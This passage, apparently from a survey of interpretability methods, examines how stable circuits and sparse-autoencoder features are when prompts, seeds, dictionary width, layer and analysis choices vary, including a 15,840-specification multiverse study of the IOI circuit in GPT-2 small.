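| Gemma-3-12B | Entailment | 65% | 54% | 43% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording changes the circuit about as much as resampling does. This is right on average, since the overlap is 62% after rewording and the ceiling from resampling is 65%. But the overlap after rewording is above the ceiling in two rows and 8 to 18 points below it in the other four. Relabelling has a clearer effect and lowers the average overlap to 42%.

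The overlap between the original and reworded circuits can exceed the split-half overlap, probably because the two halves contain different examples and each is small, while the original and reworded prompts can use all the same examples. The split-half overlap is then too low to be a strict upper limit. A fairer test would find the original circuit on one half and the reworded circuit on the other, and compare their overlap with the split-half figure.

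Even so, this is a much better way to report a paraphrase check than giving the overlap alone. Feldhus and colleagues also give lower reference points. Random sets of edges overlap by 0.7% to 5%, and circuits for different rating tasks by 24% to 49%. A relabelled prompt with an overlap of 32% has therefore changed the circuit about as much as a change of task would. The 35% ceiling for grammar in Gemma-3-12B also shows that this circuit was unstable before anyone changed the wording.

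The same comparison helps interpret the earlier results. In Méloux and colleagues' five complete rows, the overlap was 0.75 with fresh data and 0.80 with paraphrases, so paraphrasing had no visible effect beyond that of changing the data. Wu and colleagues' SVA circuits overlapped substantially within a group of templates but hardly at all between groups, and sampling error cannot explain that difference.

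### Different edges, same behaviour

Makou and colleagues used this kind of baseline to test whether circuits with different edges do different things. In their word-copying task, the model is given five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. The rule was the same in all five conditions. Four conditions each drew words from a different frequency band in the training data, and the fifth mixed the bands.

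They searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used five conditions per model and three independent draws of the data per condition, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows the average overlap between circuits from the same frequency band and from different bands, and a circuit's accuracy on words from the other end of the frequency range.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rare-word circuit on common words | Common-word circuit on rare words |
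|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43% | 29% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 86% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 97% | 92% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 83% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92% | 72% |

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands overlap by 0.366 and two from the same band by only 0.385, so the low overlap between bands is not strong evidence of specialised circuits. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap is statistically significant in every model but never larger than 0.032.

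The circuits also mostly work on one another's prompts, except in the 70M model, because that model is bad at the task to begin with. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on a new draw from its own band, its accuracy hardly changed, even in the largest model, where only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three draws.

They then sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions they had been selected in. Edges common to all five, the strict core, recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges common to at least three recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M. The strict core is therefore too small to match the full circuit, probably because the model has several interchangeable routes and the search picks a different one each time. Edges selected in only one condition had no effect on their own. When added to the strict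 core, they helped in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in the one they came from.

Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not involve circuits. They took the model's internal state at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, almost the same rate as when both prompts came from the same band.

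A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the opposite, so these six models used different parts for the two rules.

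The same search and tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Circuits of those sizes would overlap by 0.141 by chance. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests are therefore unlikely to have missed a large difference between word frequencies. They could have missed a subtle one, since a trained language model may separate two mechanisms less neatly than these small models did.

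"Interchangeable" is also a little too strong. In the largest model, circuits found on common words reached only 72% accuracy on rare words, 20 points less than rare-word circuits reached on common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word ones. That is plausible, and the pattern did not recur when they repeated the study with SVA, where the shared edges again recovered nearly all the accuracy. Still, a user who relied on the smaller circuit would get worse results on rare words. *Explanation Multiplicity*, which varies several choices at once, goes further and disputes that such circuits are interchangeable.

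A test that keeps every outgoing edge of the selected components would hide all of this. It inflated the accuracy of the strict core by up to 85 points. Very different sets of edges can therefore all look complete, and a multiverse analysis would show agreement that comes from the unselected edges.

### Edges, behaviour or mechanism

Before calculating a flip rate, a researcher has to decide when two specifications have reached the same conclusion. For Pythia-1.4B, if the conclusion is a list of edges, and two lists count as the same when their overlap is at least 0.8, almost every pair of its 15 circuits disagrees and the flip rate is close to 100%. If the conclusion is that some heads attend to the previous word and later heads use this to find and copy the target, the same circuits largely agree and the flip rate is close to zero, because the components that do this are mostly in the shared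 core.

The comparison should match the claim in the paper. Naming 26 heads is a claim about structure, and low overlap counts against it after allowing for the split-half ceiling. Most readers probably care more about the mechanism, but overlap is a poor guide to that. Makou and colleagues found that different edges can perform the same function, and Franco and colleagues found that the same Name Mover Head can produce the right name through different mechanisms.

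Behaviour is easier to test than mechanism, but comparing each circuit's accuracy on its own prompts is not enough. In the experiment with two rules, every circuit was nearly perfect on the rule it came from, and the difference appeared only when Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other rule. A multiverse over prompts should therefore keep only each circuit's selected edges and test it on the prompts of the other specifications.

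The analysis should also use accuracy, or average across prompts before calculating percentages, because percentages for single prompts are unreliable when the full model shows only a small effect. Wu and colleagues found them unreliable even when the circuit came from the prompt being tested. In one case, the error was about 20 times the effect.

A successful swap doesn't settle which mechanism the model uses, because two different mechanisms can share enough edges to pass. For IOI, a researcher who included both name orders in the multiverse could find support for the claim that the Name Mover Heads copy the right name, but reject the claim that GPT-2 small always identifies that name in the same way. To see this, the researcher would have to state the two claims separately and check what reaches the heads in each order.

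## Experiments that vary the dictionary and the layer

Researchers who study features instead of attention heads must first train or download a sparse autoencoder, which adds further choices. Two dictionaries for the same model can contain different features even when only their random seeds differ.

Every feature in a dictionary has two vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active and how strongly, and the decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Six settings can affect both:

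- Width is the number of features in the dictionary.
- Sparsity is the number of features active on each token.
- The activation function sets most strengths to zero. ReLU removes negative values, and training penalises the total of the rest. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths. JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each feature.
- The random seed fixes the starting values.
- The training data can differ in amount and in source.
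- The layer is where the dictionary reads the model. At each layer, researchers also choose between the residual stream and the output of the MLP block.

### Deciding when two features are the same

Features come in no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with pairing up their features. The usual measure of how well two features match is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

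In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, first circulated in 2025, Paulo and Belrose (2026) paired features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with encoder vectors and once with decoder directions, and they counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

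By this rule, dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds, while smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42%. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description could identify where the feature was active with 86.5% accuracy. The feature paired with it in another dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else.

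The threshold is itself an analysis choice. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose standard for "the same direction". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used 0.7 for GPT-2 small but 0.4, or 66 degrees, for Gemma 2 2B, because these were roughly the points below which adding a feature to another dictionary tended to improve it. The two models' shares of matched features are therefore not directly comparable, since each uses a different definition of a match.

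Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent their features are, and they propose a measure without a threshold. After finding the best one-to-one pairing of the n features, they average the similarities:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the decoder directions of the i-th pair, and PW-MCC stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. Suppose four pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.65 and 0.65. The PW-MCC is 0.80, while the shared fraction is 50% at a threshold of 0.7 and 100% at a threshold of 0.6. It therefore helps to report more than one measure, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does.

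The pairing algorithm seems to matter much less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) paired each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, and the set of matched features had an overlap of 0.978 with the set from the Hungarian algorithm.

### Seeds, sparsity and the activation function

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability one feature at a time. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared activation functions at the same layer and width:

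| Activation function | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

ReLU gives far more stable features than TopK at similar sparsity, as Paulo and Belrose also found. But it reconstructs the activations less well, so its stability alone is not a reason to prefer it. Within TopK, allowing more active features improves reconstruction but makes the features less stable.

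Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In Pythia-160M, their TopK dictionaries had a PW-MCC of about 0.80, among the highest of the seven types they compared, and ordinary ReLU dictionaries did worse. The difference in measures probably explains some of this, because an average over all features includes rarely active ones, and the ReLU dictionaries had many of them. For TopK, the similarity between paired features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. The studies also used different models and ways of choosing the sparsity, so there isn't enough evidence to treat either ranking as general.

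Dictionaries trained with different seeds can recover the correct features and still agree poorly with one another. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 features on artificial data made from 80 known directions. The dictionaries recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to one another was only 0.77. When a dictionary has more features than there are directions, each run can represent the same direction in a different way.

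More training data makes features more reproducible, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a strict match in the reference was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries for GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Too little data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining instability.

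### Depth, and subspaces that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained 21 dictionaries at each layer of GPT-2. Stable features became more common with depth and unstable ones less common. Results for three models show how far this extends:

| Model | Layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | Stable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features | Stable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 22% | 34% | 9% | 39% |
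| GPT-2 | 7 | 8% | 45% | 5% | 43% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3% | 48% | 4% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 14% | 42% | 5% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6% | 51% | 47% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6% | 46% | 11% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7 | 4% | 65% | 2% | 59% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12 | 1% | 56% | 2% | 48% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68% | 2% | 51% |

The GPT-2 figures for layer 7 differ a little from those in the previous table, perhaps because the number of runs was different.

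The effect of dictionary width depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, quadrupling the width cuts the unstable share from 14% to 5% at layer 4 but raises it from 6% to 47% at layer 7. A researcher who varied the width at only one layer could therefore conclude either that wider dictionaries are more stable or that they are less stable. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries shared fewer features across seeds, but they used the output of an MLP block in the same model rather than the residual stream.

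When a feature fails to reappear in a new dictionary, that dictionary may still describe the same part of activation space in another way. A plane, for example, has infinitely many pairs of axes, and any pair can locate every point in it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were spread over the whole space, and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every dictionary. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the dictionaries still recovered the plane itself.

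Individual unstable features in GPT-2 rarely recur across seeds, but the subspace they span in one dictionary closely approximates the subspace they span in another. But this subspace has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so even a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of a typical direction. The result fits the idea that different seeds produce different axes for a shared subspace, but it does not show that every unstable feature arises this way.

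The unstable features also had less effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more harm. A claim about a feature with a large effect is therefore less likely to depend on the seed, and claims about rare features need more checking.

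### Larger dictionaries have different features

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary only adds features to those of a smaller one, in which case width would affect how many features a researcher finds but not what those features are. They used eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and adding the feature duplicated it.

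Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest match in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Other features were narrower versions or combinations of features in the smallest dictionary.

Combinations arise because training rewards using few features at once. If shapes can be circles, squares or triangles and red, green or blue, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each coloured shape, so it needs only one active feature at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no feature for "blue". Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a large dictionary. A feature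 for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, astronomy, and a few others such as words starting with a capital E.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, then under suitable conditions larger dictionaries should recover a growing set of the most common directions. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches at every larger size they tested, up to 131,072. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back at still larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

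These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. Leask and colleagues also found many matches across sizes, and 94% between dictionaries of the same size. Peng and colleagues found 30% of even the small dictionary's features without a match at every larger size. A common feature may well survive a change of width, but a researcher has to check the particular feature a claim is about.

### A feature and the concept it stands for

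Papers often switch between claiming that a feature exists and claiming that the model represents a concept at a given layer. The first claim means that dictionary training reliably finds a direction that responds to the concept. The second means that the activations at that layer encode the concept, whichever features a dictionary uses to describe it.

The second claim can be true when the first is false. In the example with coloured shapes, the activations contain the colour even though the larger dictionary has no feature for blue. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar when they tested whether a single feature could detect a given concept, such as a topic or sentiment. Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens did nearly as well as the reference dictionary trained on 500 million, although for Gemma-2-2B only 2% of their features strictly matched features in the reference. The concepts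 were still easy to find, but usually in different features.

A readable feature can also be misleading about what the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but hardly any features were stable across seeds. Checking several seeds therefore exposes a problem that can't be found by reading the descriptions.

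| Setting | Threat to "this feature exists" | Threat to "the model represents this concept at this layer" |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The feature may not reappear | Small if other features carry the concept |
| Width | The feature may split or merge with others | A small dictionary may miss the concept |
| Sparsity and activation function | They change how many features recur | The concept may be in the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct |
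| Training data | Rare concepts may get no feature of their own | The dictionary may miss concepts absent from the data |
| Layer | Each layer needs its own dictionary | A result at one layer may fail at another |

Most threats in the right-hand column come from using a dictionary. A researcher can avoid them by training a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept directly from the activations. The choice of layer still matters, and showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention as well as a successful probe.

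*PhysSAE* (2026) gives a related example in networks that solve physics equations. Dictionaries trained with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the locations of causal effects were stable across networks. The first comparison varied the dictionary seed and the second varied the network seed, so the paper does not show that the causal result would hold with a new dictionary.

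### Repeating an intervention with another dictionary

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested directly whether a causal result survives a change of seed. The experiments used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five dictionaries in each of three settings. Li removed a feature, then separately removed its match from another dictionary, and compared the changes in the model's output on images that had not been used for training. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

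ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used dictionaries with random decoder directions, so the passes reflect real agreement. But the range is very wide, given that all the settings look reasonable.

Li's analysis also shows why the usual threshold of 0.7 is too loose for claims about interventions. The same error, measured at the layer where the features act, is

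1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the two features' strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, which leaves 1 − (cρ)². To get this down to 0.25, cρ must be at least √0.75, or about 0.87. Two features with a decoder similarity of 0.7 must therefore fail at that layer, even if they are active on exactly the same tokens. This cheaper test predicted the result at the model's output correctly for at least 98.7% of pairs.

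The percentages may differ for language models. Li also trained each dictionary on only 4,000 images, or at most about a million distinct tokens, and the results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that more data might have raised the percentages.

Other studies have repeated interventions while changing the dictionary's width or training data. Ghosh and colleagues ran several standard tests on dictionaries with different widths, activation functions and amounts of training data. In one test, they removed the features for one class and checked that other classes were unaffected. Scores on this class-removal test were similar at every amount of data. Scores depended heavily on the dictionary in another test, where the goal was to remove the model's knowledge of a subject without harming the rest. When Leask and colleagues varied the width, scores on a similar class-removal test tended to fall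 in larger dictionaries, though not steadily. The best width for detecting a concept with one feature differed between datasets.

Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to change its output. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) compared Llama dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 features while keeping the model, layers, prompts and evaluation the same. The dictionaries were already published, so the comparison needed no new training and others could easily copy the design.

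### A minimal dictionary multiverse

Suppose a paper claims that a feature in a middle layer of a language model marks repeated names, and that removing it lowers the logit difference on the IOI task. A small multiverse analysis could test this in two parts.

| Part | Axes | Dictionaries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and layer | Three widths × three layers (the one in the claim and its neighbours) | 9 | Often published |
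| Seed and activation function | Five seeds × two activation functions, at the claimed width and layer | 10 | Usually need training |

Testing combinations of the axes within each part matters because the effect of width can depend on the layer, as it does in Pythia-160M. Sparsity could be another axis if a collection includes several sparsity levels. Changing the training data usually requires retraining, and is most worthwhile when the concept is rare or specific to one kind of text.

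Published dictionaries are generally poorly suited to testing the effect of the random seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, everything in Gemma Scope, a large public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, so features may match across its layers partly because they shared a starting point. However, Paulo and Belrose have released their own dictionaries with several seeds, so for some models the seed can also be varied without training new dictionaries. Activation functions are harder to compare using published dictionaries, because dictionaries from different collections often differ in other settings too.

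In each dictionary, the researcher would choose the candidate feature on one set of prompts and remove it on another, because choosing and testing on the same prompts would favour features that looked good by chance. The feature may also have split into several, so the researcher should try removing a small group. Li allowed up to eight features to stand in for one. Removing randomly chosen features that are active about as often as the candidate would show how large an effect to expect from removing any feature.

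A paper should report separately on whether the layer carries the information and whether the feature is a unit of the model. If one feature has the expected effect in nearly every dictionary, both claims have support. If only groups of features do, the layer probably carries the information, but the paper should not present the feature as a unit of the model. If the effect appears only at neighbouring layers, the claim about the layer is wrong.

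In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, seeds are equivalent because there is no reason to prefer one over another. Width and activation function are uncertain because one option may be better than another, so researchers should pool results only across seeds. If a claim names a layer, results from neighbouring layers help show how specific the finding is to that layer, but they are not alternative tests of the claim.

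Five seeds can reliably reveal only serious instability. A feature with a 50% chance of reappearing in each new dictionary would appear in all four 6% of the time (0.5⁴). One with a 90% chance would do so 66% of the time, so it is hard to distinguish from a feature that always reappears. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to predict stability from six statistics that can be compared across models of different sizes. If such predictions prove reliable, researchers could retrain dictionaries only when a feature's stability is in doubt.

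## Experiments that vary many choices at once

Experiments that change one or two choices leave most combinations untested. *Explanation Multiplicity*, a much larger test published by Ajay Pravin Mahale in August 2026, searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 specifications and compared the conclusions.

The study was prompted by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Annex IV asks for the general logic of the system and its algorithms. A circuit could supply part of that, but the filing would be of little use if a second analyst with the same model and software would have filed something incompatible. Mahale also develops Glassbox, a toolkit with a patent-pending method for drafting Annex IV documents from circuits. The study's conclusion goes against such documents, so Mahale's interest in Glassbox probably didn't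 produce it.

### The grid

The study varies seven choices: how the search scores edges (seven options), the ablation method (seven), the kind of corrupted prompt (four), the metric for judging the circuit (four), the threshold a circuit must reach on that metric (three), the prompt variant (two), and the random seed that determines which prompts are sampled (five). All the options come from published implementations, and the searches use fast, gradient-based EAP-style methods.

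Two of the seven ablation methods don't use the corrupted prompts, so crossing them with the four kinds of corruption would have produced duplicates. Counting each of those two once and crossing the other five with every kind of corruption gives 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 combinations. The full grid therefore has 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications.

Mahale fixed and time-stamped the analysis plan before the main run, and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. One of the seven scoring options crashed in all 220 of its searches because of a bug in the software library. Mahale did not correct the bug, since the library was part of what the study was testing, which reduced the total to 15,840.

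The threshold determined how many edges a circuit had, from 10 to 10,000. Of the 15,840 specifications, 8,279 (52%) yielded no circuit that met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each yielded one.

### From a circuit to a statement

Two lists of edges will nearly always differ somewhere, so Mahale instead compared short statements about the circuits, of the kind an overseer of the system would read. Ordinary code applies a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement, which gives the part of the model where the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). A more detailed version adds the part of the input that matters most. Mahale decided against having a language model write the statements, because variation in its writing would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits.

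The 7,561 circuits produced nine different statements:

| Layers | Size | Specifications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Distributed | 3,107 | 41.1% |
| Late | Sparse | 2,153 | 28.5% |
| Late | Moderate | 657 | 8.7% |
| Late | Distributed | 489 | 6.5% |
| Early | Sparse | 477 | 6.3% |
| Middle | Moderate | 283 | 3.7% |
| Middle | Sparse | 269 | 3.6% |
| Middle | Distributed | 90 | 1.2% |
| Early | Moderate | 36 | 0.5% |

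The modal share is 41.1%, the share of the first statement in the table. To calculate the flip rate, the chance that two specifications drawn at random disagree, let N be the number of specifications and n the number that give a particular statement. Then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over the statements. For the first row, n(n − 1) is 3,107 × 3,106 = 9,650,342, and the nine rows add up to 15,341,442. N(N − 1) is 7,561 × 7,560 = 57,161,160. The flip rate is therefore 1 − 0.268 = 73.2%. With nine statements it could not have been much higher than 88.9%, the value if all nine were equally common. The plan had set 20% as the limit above which the statements would count as unstable.

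The two most common statements contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late ones, though a flip from "sparse" to "moderate" may not matter much. If the statement gives only the layers, 47.9% of specifications point to early layers, 43.6% to late and 8.5% to middle, and the flip rate is still 57.3%. Mahale also tried nine other ways of drawing the boundaries between the size classes, including halving and doubling every cut-off. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%, so the choice of boundaries isn't responsible for the flips.

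### A test for filing

Mahale proposes that a statement be fit to file at tolerance α only if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

With tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, the modal share must reach 95%, 90% and 80% respectively. The overseer's statement has a modal share of 41.1%, so it fails at all three tolerances, as does every other version Mahale tried. The closest, at 72.9%, was the simplest statement for a person affected by a decision, who has a separate right to an explanation under the Act. That statement has only two possible values.

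The test is attractive partly because a regulator wouldn't have to decide which ablation or metric is correct. The company filing the statement would list the options a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and report how many agree. But the company would control the list, and it could raise the modal share by adding options that agree with one another.

The loosest tolerance also allows more disagreement than it seems to. If 80% of specifications give one statement and the other 20% give another, two specifications chosen at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. This split passes the filing test, but 32% is well above the 20% at which Mahale's own plan counts statements as unstable.

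### What standardising one choice removes

Could a regulator solve the problem by prescribing one of the choices? Mahale calculated the flip rate among pairs of specifications that share the same option on a given axis:

| Axis held fixed | Flip rate | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | – |
| Metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation method | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Edge scoring | 70.2% | 3.0 |
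| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

The choice of metric matters most, and it is also the choice whose options most clearly measure different things. The four metrics are the logit difference, the KL divergence, sufficiency (how well the circuit does the task alone) and comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit harms the model). These are not equivalent in Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, so pooling them makes the finding look more fragile than it is. The 73.2% figure is still a fair criticism of a filing that names some layers but no metric. For a filing that did name its metric, the relevant figure would be 59.4%, which is still not reassuring.

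The small effect of the seed is consistent with the unstable circuits that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled prompts. They compared individual edges, and a few edges can appear or disappear without moving the circuit from the late layers to the early ones.

The table can't show what would happen if a regulator fixed two choices together. Mahale also analysed circuit size and attributed 78.8% of its variance (on a logarithmic scale) to the interaction between the ablation method and the corrupted prompts. Because the statement includes the circuit's size, fixing both choices might remove considerably more than the 5 points their separate reductions add up to.

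### Circuit size

Size is a problem for the whole analysis, because nobody chose it. It came out of the threshold rule, and the specifications ended up comparing circuits of 10 edges with circuits of 10,000. Mahale reports the flip rate within each size, together with the rate for random sets of edges of that size:

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate | Flip rate for random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
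| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Comparing only circuits of equal size cuts the flip rate from 73.2% to 27.5%, a larger drop than standardising any one of the seven axes produces. The rate is 27.1% if the statement also omits size and names only the layers. Mahale presents this as the result under the harshest conditions, and it is still above the 20% limit.

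The 27% flip rate is an average over same-size pairs, and it doesn't match the rate at any single size in the table. Of those pairs, 89% come from two rows, the circuits of 10 edges and those of 10,000. Pairs of 10-edge circuits disagree 45% of the time, and pairs of 10,000-edge circuits never do. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges the flip rate is 45%, or 46% without the 10-edge circuits, so the 27% average understates the disagreement at small and medium sizes.

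The perfect agreement among large circuits means very little, because random sets of 1,000 edges or more also always produce the same statement. Those random sets touch all 156 heads and MLP blocks, and a circuit of 10,000 edges contains 31% of all the edges in the model. A company whose specifications all led to 10,000-edge circuits would therefore pass the filing test with a modal share of 100%, even though it could have got the same statement by picking edges at random. The test needs a comparison with random circuits of the same size. When Mahale pooled all the sizes, the real circuits looked less stable than random ones (73.2% against 67.7%), but with size held fixed they were more stable (27.5% against 42.3%).

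The contradiction between the two leading statements, "early, distributed" and "late, sparse", is also mainly a contrast between huge circuits and tiny ones. All 2,067 circuits of 10,000 edges gave the same statement, which must be "early, distributed" because the only other statement common enough describes sparse circuits. The "late, sparse" statements must come mostly from circuits of 10 or 20 edges. The early layers may not even be special in the huge circuits. If the rule counts components and each of its three bands has four layers, a circuit that touches every component is tied between the bands, and the code labels it "early" only because of how it breaks ties.

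Much the same applies to the study's finding that the median pair of circuits has a Jaccard overlap of only 4%. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 10/10,000, or 0.1%. By the counts in the table, about 47% of pairs differ so much in size that their overlap could not exceed 4% whatever edges they contained. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing circuits with the same target number of edges.

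Mahale acknowledges most of this and calls size a general hazard for multiverse analyses that select objects of different sizes. The criticism relies on a breakdown that Mahale published.

### How ties can create agreement

Ties matter in another study, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026). Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They varied which kind of circuit they extracted, how they represented attention heads, how much loss they allowed, and how they compared the results.

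One comparison was between an ordinary model and one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. The ten most connected heads in each had an average overlap of 0.67, or about eight heads in common. But many heads had equal scores, and the code broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favours the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.03, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. A separate method with no ties at the cut-off gave an overlap of 0.006, about what chance would produce.

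A coarser conclusion was more robust. Sheng and Fu ranked three training procedures by the size of the resulting circuits. The ranking was the same whether they represented each head's inputs jointly or separately, but it changed when they raised the allowed loss from 0.04 to 0.08.

Some choices are never listed as axes because nobody recognizes them as choices. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two implementations of head ablation in GPT-2 small, one of them taken from existing code. Both were supposed to ablate the same head, but they intervened at different points in the block. The effects they measured were almost uncorrelated across heads (r = 0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap. One of the two implementations was wrong, so the difference between them is an error to fix rather than an axis to include. If a multiverse relies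 on one library, as Mahale's does, an error like this in the library would affect every specification.

### Circuits that barely do the task

The smallest circuits in Mahale's study, which have 10 edges, are right on 51% of prompts, while guessing between the two names would give 50%. They account for a third of all the statements. Probably no one would defend one of them as an explanation of how GPT-2 small does the task.

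Circuits with only a handful of edges may have passed the threshold rule because of the metrics. The rule rejected 78% of specifications that used sufficiency, 68% with the logit difference and 63% with the KL divergence, but only 0.3% with comprehensiveness, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications, compared with 25% of the design. Comprehensiveness measures the damage from removing a circuit, and a handful of edges can be important to the model without being able to do anything alone. Those edges could support a claim about necessity, but not one about the general logic of the system.

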